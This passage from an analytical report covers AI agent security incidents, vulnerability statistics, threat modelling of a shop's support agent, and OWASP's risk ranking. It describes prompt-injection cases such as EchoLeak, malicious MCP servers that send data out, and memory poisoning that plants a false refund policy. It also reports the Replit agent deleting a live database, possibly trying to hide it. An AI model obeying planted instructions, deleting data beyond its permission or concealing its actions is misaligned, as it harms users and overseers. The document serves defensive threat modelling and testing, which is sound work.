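| Incidents that happened | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Public incidents, by date of occurrence | 100 | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Public incidents, by date of disclosure | 40 | 70 | 90 | 100 |

The last two rows describe the same 300 incidents. Nothing changed, but the problem appears to shrink by 60% in one row and grow by 150% in the other.

Counts for recent periods are nearly always incomplete. The registry's data stop on 5 September 2026, so its count for that year is missing almost four months, and probably also some earlier incidents that had not yet become public. Zero Day Clock compares unfinished years only with the same point in previous years. Reporting delays need a different fix, such as counting, in every year, only the incidents that became public within 90 days of happening.

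Entry dates are the least informative because they depend on when the compiler updates the catalogue. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to find flaws in other people's software, and the company lists findings in a public ledger. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic published the ledger on 22 May and didn't update it until around the start of September, when it added a backlog. A chart by entry date would show no new findings over the summer and then a surge, even if the findings had come in steadily.

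Compilers also correct old records and add events they missed. Kumar and colleagues review the live registry every week but keep the version of 5 September separate so others can reproduce their results. The difference between that version and a later one would include old incidents as well as new ones.

Even when every incident is dated correctly, the count can rise because agents are used more. If incidents double while the number of agent runs triples, the risk per run has fallen by a third. An insurer would still face twice as many cases, but a company that judged safety by the total would wrongly conclude that agents had become less safe.

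### The surge in recorded software flaws in 2026

A count of discoveries can grow much faster than a count of attacks. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records published in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) relayed a forecast of roughly 66,000, which had already been updated in response to unexpectedly high numbers.

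The number of flaws known to be exploited has grown more slowly than the number published. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that 45% more flaws were published in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more were newly listed as exploited. Cisco's research group Talos made a similar comparison with a year earlier, using the US government's list of exploited flaws. Published flaws rose by 105% and exploited flaws by 37%, as Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

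Microsoft's monthly releases are an extreme case. The company averaged about 100 vulnerability advisories a month before June, then published 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026). By Talos's count, attackers had already exploited three of September's flaws and one of October's. Many of the flaws had probably been in old code for years, so Microsoft's products had not become 14 times as dangerous, and customers who installed the fixes were safer than before. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code.

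VulnCheck also reports newly exploited flaws as a share of newly published ones. The share fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, and Cornelißen reports that it was still about 1.4% in mid-November. The fall shows that discovery was outpacing known attacks, and the steady share since then means that both have grown at about the same rate. VulnCheck listed 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 and 1,363 by 13 November, so if it counted them the same way, the monthly number more than doubled after June. Google's threat analysts also found more exploited flaws, 141 from January to August compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

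A team that had seen only the steady percentage might have thought its workload was steady too. Changes in record-keeping also affect the percentage. The CVE Program has allowed more organisations to issue CVE numbers, which explains some of the growth in published flaws and would lower the exploited share even if attackers and researchers behaved as before. For this reason, Zero Day Clock shows the counts of published and exploited flaws side by side but does not divide one by the other.

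Exploitation also often becomes known months or years after a flaw is published, so the final share for 2026 will probably be higher. Garrity partly avoids this problem by counting only exploitation in the first 31 days after publication. About 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 were exploited that quickly, which Garrity considers in line with 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). This is probably the best evidence that, by mid-2026, early exploitation had not grown as fast as the discovery of flaws.

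Attackers don't seem especially drawn to flaws found with AI. Of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Anthropic's researchers account for 442 of the year's CVE numbers, two of them with known exploitation, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Attackers have had less time to exploit recent discoveries, though, so these shares may rise as well.

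Agent catalogues could go through a similar surge. If researchers turned the same AI tools on agent products and added 500 vulnerability reports to the registry, its total would double and the share of entries recording realised harm would fall from 38% to about 19%, without any change in what attackers did. A rise in exploitation would be a better sign of growing danger to agents. VulnCheck listed 28 exploited flaws in AI products, including agents and the software around them, in the first half of 2026. Garrity describes this as an increase but gives no earlier figure for comparison.

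### What dates can establish

Dates are often more useful for single cases than for totals. One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of incident happens in practice. Malicious MCP servers have been known to be more than a theoretical danger since September 2025, when Koi reported the fake Postmark server, and this would be true even if the catalogues had missed nearly every other case. Showing that a case was the first is harder, since an earlier one may have gone unnoticed.

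The order of events can also rule out an explanation. Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August 2025, three days after the attacker had copied Cloudflare's support cases, so the disconnection could not have protected those cases.

A recurrence shows that a fix was incomplete. In July 2024, Microsoft fixed a flaw that let attackers misuse Copilot through emailed instructions, and six months later Aim Labs found another, EchoLeak. The second discovery doesn't show how many attacks the first fix prevented. A long period without new reports is also weak evidence that a fix worked, because researchers may have moved on to another product.

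Dated records can also show how quickly attackers act on a published flaw. LMDeploy, a toolkit for running language models, had a flaw that let outsiders make its server send requests to other machines on the owner's internal network. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) gives the first observed attempt to exploit it as 03:35 UTC on 22 April 2026. How fast that was depends on when the clock starts:

| Starting point | Time to the first observed attempt |
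|---|---|
| Advisory on the project's own GitHub page, 18 April, 15:09 | 3 days, 12 hours and 26 minutes |
| CVE entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, 20 April, 21:16 | 30 hours and 19 minutes |
| Advisory on GitHub's main advisory page, 21 April, 15:04 | 12 hours and 31 minutes |

Sysdig uses the last of these because advisories on individual projects' pages are hard to search. That is reasonable for measuring how much warning most defenders had, but an attacker watching LMDeploy's page could have started three days earlier.

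The attempt targeted a honeypot, a decoy server Sysdig had set up to attract attackers, so it had no known victim. Sysdig set up the decoy only after the advisory was published, so the decoy could not have recorded an earlier attack. No public exploit code existed, but Sysdig believes the advisory contained enough detail to write an exploit. Sysdig also suggests that language models make this easier, but offers no evidence that this attacker used one. Although Sysdig sells software that detects such attacks, its timeline is specific enough to be useful.

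OpenEMR, a medical records system, is a similar case to LMDeploy. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five flaws in the system in November 2026, within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. These attacks also hit decoys, which recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses over 23 days. Neither LMDeploy's flaw nor any of OpenEMR's was on the US government's list of exploited flaws when the accounts appeared, so a team that waited for a listing would have acted too late.

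The fast cases don't show how long attackers usually take. For flaws that VulnCheck listed as exploited, the median time from publication to exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers may have become faster, but the surge in new flaws may also have lowered the median by giving them more to choose from. The share of these flaws exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, which is a shift towards slower exploitation. Both measures leave out the large majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited.

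Whatever the typical time is, this case is enough to show a team running LMDeploy on a server open to the internet that a monthly update schedule can leave the server exposed to a known flaw for weeks after attacks begin. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. A team that gave itself three days to fix LMDeploy would have finished before the first observed attempt only if it had started from the advisory of 18 April, and then with about 12 hours to spare.

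## Using incident records to build a threat model

A team can learn from how an incident happened without knowing how common such incidents are. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, takes four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. Incident records help most with the second question, because a good record describes all the steps that led to damage or to a convincing demonstration that damage was possible. They can also suggest ways to test whether the defences are good enough.

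### Methods that teams already use

Microsoft developed STRIDE, which is named after six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Leath and Huang (2026) describe the usual method in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*. A team divides the system into components, marks the trust boundaries between them, and looks for each kind of threat at each boundary. A trust boundary is where data or commands pass between components that the team trusts to different degrees, such as a public website and a database. The method is harder to apply to an agent because the model decides while it runs which boundaries to cross. The security firm Bishop Fox adds that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. STRIDE has no step for past incidents, though a team can use them as examples.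 EchoLeak is clearly information disclosure. The Replit deletion resembles tampering or denial of service, but a team thinking only about attackers might miss it.

Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model and its data up to the marketplace where agents interact with users and each other. A team lists the threats in each layer, looks for attacks that cross layers, rates every threat by likelihood and impact, plans its defences and keeps monitoring. *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which the Alliance released for open peer review in June, has ten layers. Huang's method doesn't include looking up past incidents, so a team would use them when rating likelihood or as threat intelligence during monitoring.

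OWASP's guide describes 17 threats, each with scenarios and defences. It includes six questions to help a team identify which threats apply, such as whether the agent relies on stored memory or works with other agents. Most of the scenarios are hypothetical, but some describe real incidents, including the tampered Amazon Q extension and the Replit deletion. The shorter Agentic Top 10 draws on incidents and expert opinion. Its launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario), lists an incident for six of the ten categories.

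MITRE ATLAS makes the most direct use of incidents, through its case studies. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025 and had begun to grade techniques by the evidence behind them, with "feasible", for example, meaning that a technique has worked in research. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases and started rapid-response reports on new incidents. In an investigation of OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) mapped attack patterns to ATLAS techniques to find chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on. However, ATLAS is about adversaries, so it would not prompt a team that used nothing else to consider accidents.

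Methods that start from the design can also produce more advice than a team can act on. Leath and Huang built a tool that applies STRIDE and MAESTRO to an agent's code. It made 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent. Incident records can make such a list more concrete by showing how several small weaknesses combined.

### From a record to a test

The following procedure can supplement any of these methods:

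1. Draw the system and mark its trust boundaries.
2. Retrieve records that involve the same attack surfaces, and records with relevant triggers on any surface.
3. Rewrite each record as the conditions that had to hold for the incident to happen.
4. Check each condition against the design.
5. Choose a control that removes at least one of the conditions.
6. Write a test that fails if the condition comes back.
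7. Add plausible threats that no record shows.

If several records have the same conditions, the team needs to analyse them only once.

### A support agent for an online shop

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that handles 600 emails a day. The agent can do the following:

- It reads every email that arrives at the support address and can reply to any address.
- It can read all customers' records in the shop's database. It can also add notes on how it settled a case, and it searches old notes for guidance, but it can't delete anything.
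- It can refund up to $200 without approval. Its system prompt explains when a customer is due a refund.
- It checks on parcels through a third-party MCP server, which the shop runs on its own machine and updates automatically.

Anyone can write to the support address, so the first trust boundary lies between incoming email and the agent. Other boundaries separate the agent from the database, the refund system and outgoing email, because a mistake there could expose data or cost money. The MCP server needs its own boundary, since it runs code that the shop didn't write and returns text that the agent reads. The notes are easy to overlook because they sit inside the shop's database, but the agent writes them partly from what customers have told it.

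The team next needs to find relevant records. Kumar and colleagues sort incidents in the Agent Incident Registry into 12 attack surfaces, none specific to customer service. The shop's agent could fit under enterprise assistants, consumer chatbots, MCP servers and memory stores, so the team should search all four. The team can also search and filter the entries in Emmanuel Guilherme's index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*.

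Searching by surface would still miss the Replit deletion because it involved a coding agent, so the team also needs to search by trigger, the way an incident began. The registry has eight trigger categories: indirect prompt injection, direct prompt injection, malicious components, conventional vulnerabilities, misuse, the physical environment, autonomous action without an adversary, and "other". Only the physical environment is clearly irrelevant to the shop.

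OWASP's categories are less reliable for this search because the same incident can appear under different headings. OWASP's guide gives both Amazon Q and Replit as examples of supply-chain attacks, but in the launch post for the Top 10, Sotiropoulos and colleagues use Amazon Q as an example of tool misuse and Replit as one of rogue agents.

Suppose the team picks three records, one from each main pattern: EchoLeak, the malicious Postmark server and the Replit deletion.

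In **EchoLeak**, an email from outside made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data through an image loaded through a Microsoft Teams service. If the team recorded the condition as "images can load through Teams", it would find that the shop doesn't use Teams and might conclude that the shop was safe. It would be more useful to record four conditions: untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out (together called the lethal trifecta), plus a model that follows the planted instruction.

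All four could hold at the shop, and data can get out more easily than in EchoLeak because the agent can reply to the attacker. The shop can't stop reading customers' emails, and it can't rely on the model to refuse every hostile instruction, but software outside the model can link each case to one customer's account. The database would then return only that customer's records, and the mail system would send replies only to the address on the account. An attacker who forged a customer's address would not receive the reply, which would go to the real customer. But customers who write from an unregistered address would need help from a person.

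To test the database restriction, the team should send the database a request for another customer's record, as if the model had obeyed an attacker. A test that used only a hostile email could pass because the model happened to refuse it, even if the restriction didn't work. Hostile emails are useful for testing the model, but the team would need to run each one many times.

The malicious Postmark server, a package that let agents send email, also sent its author a blind copy of every message. The attack required a company to run an outside developer's code, give it sensitive data, and let it send that data somewhere the developer could read it. A company that had installed an earlier, harmless version also had to accept the malicious update without review. All of these conditions hold at the shop, where the agent sends customers' names and addresses to the parcel server along with their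 tracking numbers.

The shop could set a network rule that lets the server contact only the parcel carrier. The same rule would not have stopped the original theft, because the copies left through the email service the server was supposed to use. It is more promising for the shop because a parcel-tracking service has no reason to forward messages. A team therefore has to choose controls that suit its own system, which may differ from the one in the record.

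Other records can improve the control. The fake Postgres server sent out the machine's name as soon as somebody installed it, so the rule should also apply during installation. The slide deck *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) recommends keeping outside components at a fixed version and running third-party MCP servers in a sandbox. A fixed version prevents unexpected updates but doesn't help if that version is already malicious. To test the network rule, the team can replace the server with a harmless one that tries to send data to another address.

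Accounts differ on whether the Replit agent tried to hide its deletion. Sotiropoulos writes that it did, although the agent later admitted the deletion frankly. In either case, the agent had permission to take a damaging action, the only restriction was an instruction not to, and nothing paused it before it acted.

The exact incident couldn't happen at the shop, because the support agent has no permission to delete anything. But the same conditions apply to refunds. The agent can pay out money, and only the system prompt restricts when it does so. The $200 limit applies to each refund, not to the total, so in the worst case the agent could pay out 600 × $200 = $120,000 in a day.

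Requiring a person to approve every refund might not help much. In one of OWASP's scenarios, reviewers for an expense system face thousands of minor requests and approve fraudulent ones without looking closely. The shop could instead have the payment system refuse a second refund for the same order and stop issuing refunds once they reach $2,000 in a day, until somebody investigates. That would limit the loss, though it wouldn't prevent every wrong refund.

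The team can test this without an attacker by having the payment system process a refund and then report that the request timed out. A conscientious agent may well request the refund again, and the payment system should refuse the second payment.

### A threat that no record shows

The team also needs to consider how the shop's own combination of parts could fail. OWASP describes an attacker who plants a false refund policy in memory that customer-service agents share. Something similar could happen at the shop if a customer writes that it always gives a full refund for late parcels, and the agent includes this in its note on the case. When another customer complains about a late parcel, the agent could find the note and treat it as policy. Every refund could be under $200 and go to a real customer, so none would look obviously wrong.

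Suppose the team finds no incident like this in the catalogues. The nearest case might be an attack on Google's Gemini that Sotiropoulos describes, where planted text entered the model's long-term memory and affected its answers weeks later. That attack makes the mechanism more believable, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it to obtain refunds.

The team should still keep the threat in its model, entering "none found" where the record would go and listing where and when it searched. The threat depends on three conditions in the design: customers can influence the notes, the agent consults notes from other customers' cases, and it can issue refunds based on them. The team can then choose a control and write a test as it would for any other threat. It should remove the threat only if a design change removes one of these conditions, not because another year has passed without a recorded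 case.

This approach could produce an endless list if the team included every threat it could imagine, so a reasonable rule is to keep a threat only if somebody can trace a complete path for it through the shop's actual components. The false refund policy passes this test, but the shop can drop OWASP's threats that depend on several agents working together, because it has only one agent.

The control for EchoLeak, which limits the agent to one customer's records, could also stop the false policy from spreading if it covered the agent's notes. The agent then couldn't read notes it had written about other customers. Because this control could block both attacks, it is a chokepoint for the shop and a good one to build first. The agent would no longer learn from other customers' past cases, so staff would have to write down any guidance they wanted it to follow.

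The table brings together the main results.

| Record | Condition | Present or absent | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An outsider can put text in front of the agent | Present | None, because the agent has to read customers' emails | None |
| EchoLeak | The agent can read data that the outsider has no right to see | Present | The database returns only the current customer's records | Request another customer's record; the database must refuse |
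| EchoLeak | Data can reach the outsider without approval | Present | The mail system replies only to the address on the account | Try to send a reply elsewhere; the mail system must refuse |
| Malicious Postmark server | A new version runs without review | Present | The shop fixes the version and reviews updates | Offer a newer version in a test environment; the installed version must not change |
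| Malicious Postmark server | The server can pass data to its author | Present | A network rule allows contact only with the parcel carrier | Run a harmless server that contacts another address; the connection must fail |
| Replit deletion | The agent can delete live data | Absent | The shop keeps the agent's current permissions | Try to delete a test record with the agent's account; the database must refuse |
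| Replit deletion | Only an instruction prevents a costly action | Present for refunds | The payment system blocks repeat refunds and enforces a daily limit | Report a timeout after a refund; the payment system must refuse a second one |
| None found | The agent can treat one customer's claim as policy for others | Present | The agent sees notes only from the current customer's cases | Plant a false note in one account and open a case for another; the database must not return the note |

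The condition marked "absent" also has a test, because a developer might later let the agent delete duplicate records without remembering why it lacked that permission. Leath and Huang consider such drift the main problem with threat models. They recommend repeating the analysis with every proposed code change and showing developers only the threats that the change adds or alters. They are promoting their own tool for this, but a team can get part of the benefit by running its tests after each change.

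### Checking a test suite against the records

Incident records can also show which kinds of failure a set of tests leaves out. Kumar and colleagues tried this with InjecAgent, a benchmark that measures how well agents resist indirect prompt injection. Each of its 1,054 cases pairs one of 62 attacks with one of 17 tools that a user might ask an agent to use. In every case, the tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction.

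Kumar and colleagues matched each tool to the kind of agent likely to use it. Dividing the numbers of cases by 62 gives the numbers of tools.

| Attack surface in the registry | InjecAgent cases | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise assistants | 434 | 7 |
| Browser agents | 434 | 7 |
| Coding agents | 186 | 3 |
| The other nine surfaces | 0 | 0 |

InjecAgent covers three of the registry's 12 surfaces. The surfaces it misses include MCP servers, plugins, memory stores and multi-agent systems. Adding ten more attacks would create 170 new cases without covering another surface, so a benchmark's size is a poor guide to how many surfaces it covers.

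The result depends somewhat on how Kumar and colleagues matched the tools to surfaces. InjecAgent runs all its cases in a generic test program, which they could have counted as a fourth surface, "agent framework". One of the 12 surfaces is "other", which no benchmark could be expected to cover fully.

InjecAgent and the registry differ more clearly in what triggers a failure. An attacker starts every InjecAgent case, whereas 92 failures in the registry began without one. An agent could get a perfect score on InjecAgent and still delete a live database by mistake. InjecAgent was built to test injection, so this isn't a flaw, but it would be a mistake for a company to use it as a general safety test.

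Other well-known benchmarks don't fill the gap either. AgentDojo's 629 security cases also depend on an attacker, although it checks what the agent changed in its test environment rather than only what it wrote. AgentHarm tests whether agents refuse harmful requests, not whether they cause harm while trying to help. To cover accidents, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and how it recovers from errors, without hostile text. The shop's payment timeout is a test of this kind.

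The shop can audit its own tests in the same way. Suppose it has 50 tests that each use a hostile email. Six of the registry's triggers are relevant, excluding "other" and the physical environment. The emails cover one of them, or two if the team counts instructions from a customer as direct prompt injection. Another 50 emails might reveal more weaknesses in the model but would cover no more triggers. The tests in the table add malicious components and failures without an attacker, but conventional vulnerabilities and misuse remain uncovered.

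An audit like this can find only gaps that match something in the catalogue. It also doesn't show how many tests each trigger should get, and Kumar and colleagues advise against deciding this by the number of records.

### Counts, rankings and empty searches

MAESTRO and many companies' risk forms require a likelihood for every threat, but the number of matching records is not a reliable estimate of it. If the shop finds 40 records of injections and four of agents that made wrong payments, injection is not necessarily ten times as likely, because the difference could reflect how many researchers publish injections. Kumar and colleagues rule out using the registry for risk scores or automated decisions about severity.

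Enkrypt AI is less careful on the registry's website, where it says that people can query the data to check a claim such as "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents" instead of relying on opinion. Such a query covers only the recorded attacks, and Enkrypt AI acknowledges on the same page that the registry provides no base rates for deployed agents.

For common mistakes, the shop can get a better estimate from its own cases. If staff check 1,000 randomly chosen cases and find three wrong refunds, the rate is 0.3%, or about two a day at 600 emails. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.9%, but the shop knows how many cases it checked. This method won't work for rare attacks, so the team can leave their likelihood as "unknown" and set priorities by how much damage an attack could do, who could attempt it and how many safeguards it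 would have to get past.

Ranking vendors by their number of records is a similar mistake, and Enkrypt AI warns against using its registry as a leaderboard. If the shop were choosing between parcel-tracking servers, it would learn more from how quickly each vendor fixed its known flaws and how much access each server needs.

An empty search result is also weak evidence of safety, because the team may have missed a relevant record. Krawczyk and colleagues found that optional fields in the AI Incident Database, such as attacker intent and failure type, are often blank, so a full-text search is less likely to miss records than a filter on those fields.

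The search terms matter just as much. If the shop had looked only for support agents that issued wrong refunds, it would have missed EchoLeak, the Postmark server and the Replit deletion, even though its own design shares important conditions with all three.

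## Whether incident data improves on expert judgement

A team that has to rank threats can ask experts, count incidents or combine the two. OWASP tried combining them for the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the most serious risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). According to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents, this list covers a model used as one component of an application, while the separate OWASP Agentic Top 10 applies once the model can call tools, keep memories between sessions and cause effects elsewhere. Many incidents fall on the boundary between the two lists, so OWASP recommends reading both.

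### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For the new edition, which OWASP (2026) published in early August, the project also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to the software security company ReversingLabs. Its classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort, leaving out 14%. The robustness analysis mentioned earlier, which covers the same number of incidents, marks the contested ones.

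OWASP calls all these records incidents, but vulnerability databases also list flaws that nobody has exploited. Advait Patel, who created the OWASP tool DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the data show what has caused real-world harm, but some of the records probably show only what researchers have found.

The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. The project's leaders said they didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The incidents could still noticeably change a risk's rank if the vote and the data were far apart. Steve Wilson, who led the project with Rock Lambros, said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking. Wilson also works for Exabeam, a security company (Constantin, 2026).

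The table shows the risks for which accounts of the list explain how the vote and the data compared, or what moved the ranking.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Vote and incident data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten on incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs) | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
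| Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use of computing power or money) | 10 | 6 | Rose because of the vote |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top on incidents |

Comparing the 2025 and 2026 rankings doesn't show how much difference the data made, because practitioners' opinions and several definitions also changed. Unbounded consumption rose further than any other risk, and Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes this to the vote. Improper output handling, in which software uses a model's output without checking it, fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP had widened the category. Isolating the effect of the incidents would require comparing the final ranking with one based only on the 2026 vote.

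The result also depends on how the project made votes and incident counts comparable. A weighted average of ranks would probably not have put prompt injection first. It ranked first in the vote but eleventh at best on incidents, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If sensitive information disclosure ranked second on both measures, as the reported agreement suggests, its average of 2 would have put it ahead of prompt injection.

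Scores that reflect the size of a lead can produce the published order, as in this invented example:

| Risk | Vote score | Incident score | 75% vote, 25% incidents | 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 4 | 76 | 52 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 76 | 60 | 72 | 68 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 88 | 37 | 54 |

With equal weights, prompt injection would drop from first to last of the three, even with the same expert opinions and incidents. Someone has to choose the weights, so the combined ranking relies on expert judgement for the weights as well as the vote.

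The standard statistical rule for combining two unbiased estimates of the same quantity, when their errors are independent, is to weight each by the inverse of its error variance. Under that rule, incidents should get a 25% weight if their error variance is three times the vote's, which means a typical error about 1.7 times as large. But the errors aren't independent, because practitioners read about many of the same cases that enter the databases. A vote on which risks matter most also doesn't measure the same quantity as a count of cases.

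This also makes agreement between expert judgement and the incident record less convincing. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the project, said in an OWASP press release that the two agree most clearly on excessive agency. Publicity about a few dramatic failures could have made excessive agency more prominent in both. The case for limiting agents' permissions is stronger when it rests on individual incidents, such as the PocketOS deletion, where narrower permissions would clearly have prevented the damage.

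### Why prompt injection ranked low on incidents

OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to a "defence effect". It argues, in a report quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, that teams "fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If so, the count understates a danger that companies spend heavily to contain.

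This is possible, and newer models do resist injections much better. However, Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) takes the low count to mean that the defences are working. The count alone can't show this, because it would also be low if attackers rarely tried or nobody noticed when they succeeded. Without a separate measure of defensive effort, anyone could attribute a low count for any risk to good defences.

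Injections are prominent in agent catalogues such as AIMultiple's, which gives some reason to doubt that good defences alone explain their scarcity elsewhere. OWASP could reply that companies have had less time to defend agents than chatbots. Alternatively, the catalogues may draw more on researchers' own publications, where injections are common, than on vulnerability databases.

One rival explanation is that vendors fix injections in the services they host without requesting CVE numbers, so vulnerability databases miss them. Successful attacks may also go unnoticed or be recorded as data leaks of unknown origin.

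The classifiers could also have put injections under other headings, because prompt injection is a way into a system, while some other headings, such as sensitive information disclosure, describe results. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes a diagram in OWASP's report that arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways in on the outside, factors that make an attack worse in the middle, and impacts at the centre. A single attack can pass through all three rings. EchoLeak began with an injection, got further because Copilot's output was handled unsafely, and ended by exposing confidential data. If a classifier labelled EchoLeak only by its result, the count for prompt injection wouldn't rise.

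Classifying incidents by root cause can also hide a language model's involvement. Vulnerability advisories usually identify the fault in the code, such as a missing permission check, and have no standard field to show that a language model was involved. A prompt injection that exploited the missing check might therefore appear as an ordinary access-control flaw.

Finally, injections may be uncommon outside research because criminals find phishing and stolen passwords easier. These explanations predict different things:

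| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Companies' logs contain many attempts, and similar companies with weaker defences suffer more successful ones |
| Vendors fix hosted services quietly | Vendors' private records contain many injections that never received a CVE number |
| Nobody notices successful attacks | Searches of complete logs find unreported injections, and monitoring misses harmless test injections |
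| Classifiers use another label | Prompt injection rises sharply when reviewers give each existing record every label that fits |
| Attackers seldom use injection | Logs contain few attempts, even against poorly defended applications |

Recoding the existing records would be the easiest test, though it couldn't recover an injection that the source didn't mention. A company could test its own monitoring by sending its agents 100 harmless injections that it knows will work and counting the alerts. If only 20 were noticed, the absence of injections from its incident log would be weak evidence that none had occurred. More than one explanation could be true, so each test would need to show how much of the shortfall its explanation accounts for.

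How companies should spend their money depends partly on whether defences are keeping the count low. If they are, cutting them would lead to more successful attacks, but if the count is low because attackers seldom use injection, some of the money might do more good elsewhere. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models learn to detect them, so even a company that sees few injections now has a reason to limit what a manipulated model can do.

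### Why misinformation ranked high on incidents

OWASP defines misinformation as wrong, incomplete or unsupported output that seems credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent. It can occur without an attacker. Misinformation ranked low in the vote but high in the incident data, and Respan describes this gap as the widest on the list.

Mend.io, which sells tools for checking software, thinks practitioners concentrate on attackers and that the most expensive failures have no attacker. The first point is plausible, because security teams' tests often leave out accidents. The second doesn't follow from the ranking, which counts recorded incidents but doesn't measure their cost. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that invents a software flaw and wastes three hours of an engineer's time, and ten such mistakes could easily cost less than one deleted database.

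Misinformation may also be over-represented in the sources. Piao and colleagues suspected this of the AI Incident Database, and OWASP's harm database could have the same bias. Vulnerability databases probably contain few records of wrong answers, since vendors rarely treat a hallucination as a security flaw. If misinformation ranked high in the harm database but low in the others, its overall rank would depend mainly on how many records OWASP took from each. Publishing a separate ranking for each source would show whether this is the case.

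OWASP argues that the incident record understates prompt injection, but takes the high count for misinformation as evidence that practitioners underestimated that risk. Both conclusions may be correct, but a record too incomplete to rank one risk could also be misleading about the other.

The low votes for misinformation also do not necessarily show that practitioners misjudged how often it occurs. Some may consider it common but less severe than data theft, or think product teams should handle it. A better survey would ask separately how often each risk causes harm, how severe the harm is and how much a security team can do about it. Incident data could then help check the answers about frequency.

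### Testing whether catalogues help

OWASP's exercise can't show whether the vote or the incident data was more accurate, because nobody knows the correct ranking. Experiments can answer the narrower question of whether people identify threats better with a catalogue.

*The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls in Security Risk Assessment* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of air traffic management professionals who all used the same risk assessment method. Those without security expertise received a catalogue of threats and controls, either general or specific to air traffic management, while security experts worked without one. The non-experts identified threats and controls of about the same quality as the experts did.

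This is encouraging for small companies without a security specialist. But it doesn't show how much the catalogues helped, because that would require a comparison with non-experts who worked without them. The study was also small, so it could have missed a real difference between the groups.

Experts valued catalogues for providing a shared vocabulary and a way to check that they had forgotten nothing. Non-experts worried about finding their way around them, especially the large, general ones. A beginner may therefore get little from an index of 7,000 unsorted entries that an expert could search easily.

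The catalogues in the experiment listed threats and controls, not how past incidents unfolded. An incident timeline shows in more detail how one failure led to another, but readers may also fixate on that sequence. To test for both effects in AI agents, researchers could give many teams the same agent design with ten hidden weaknesses, five that resemble published incidents and five that do not. They would randomly assign teams to also receive the incident timelines, a general list of threats, or nothing more, and give every team the same amount of time.

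The records would have helped if the teams with timelines found more of the familiar weaknesses than the other teams and just as many of the unfamiliar ones. If they found more familiar weaknesses but fewer unfamiliar ones, the records would have narrowed their search. A total score could hide this difference, since a team that found all five familiar weaknesses and no unfamiliar ones would score the same as a team that found five of both kinds combined. The judges would also need to count false alarms, because a long list of implausible threats takes time to work through.

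OWASP's method needs a different kind of test. Researchers could compare how well the 2026 rankings based on votes alone, incidents alone and both combined predict the following year's harms. They would need to measure those harms with different data, such as insurance claims or complete records from a group of companies. Using the same public databases would unfairly favour the incident ranking, because sources that missed injections in one year would probably miss them in the next.

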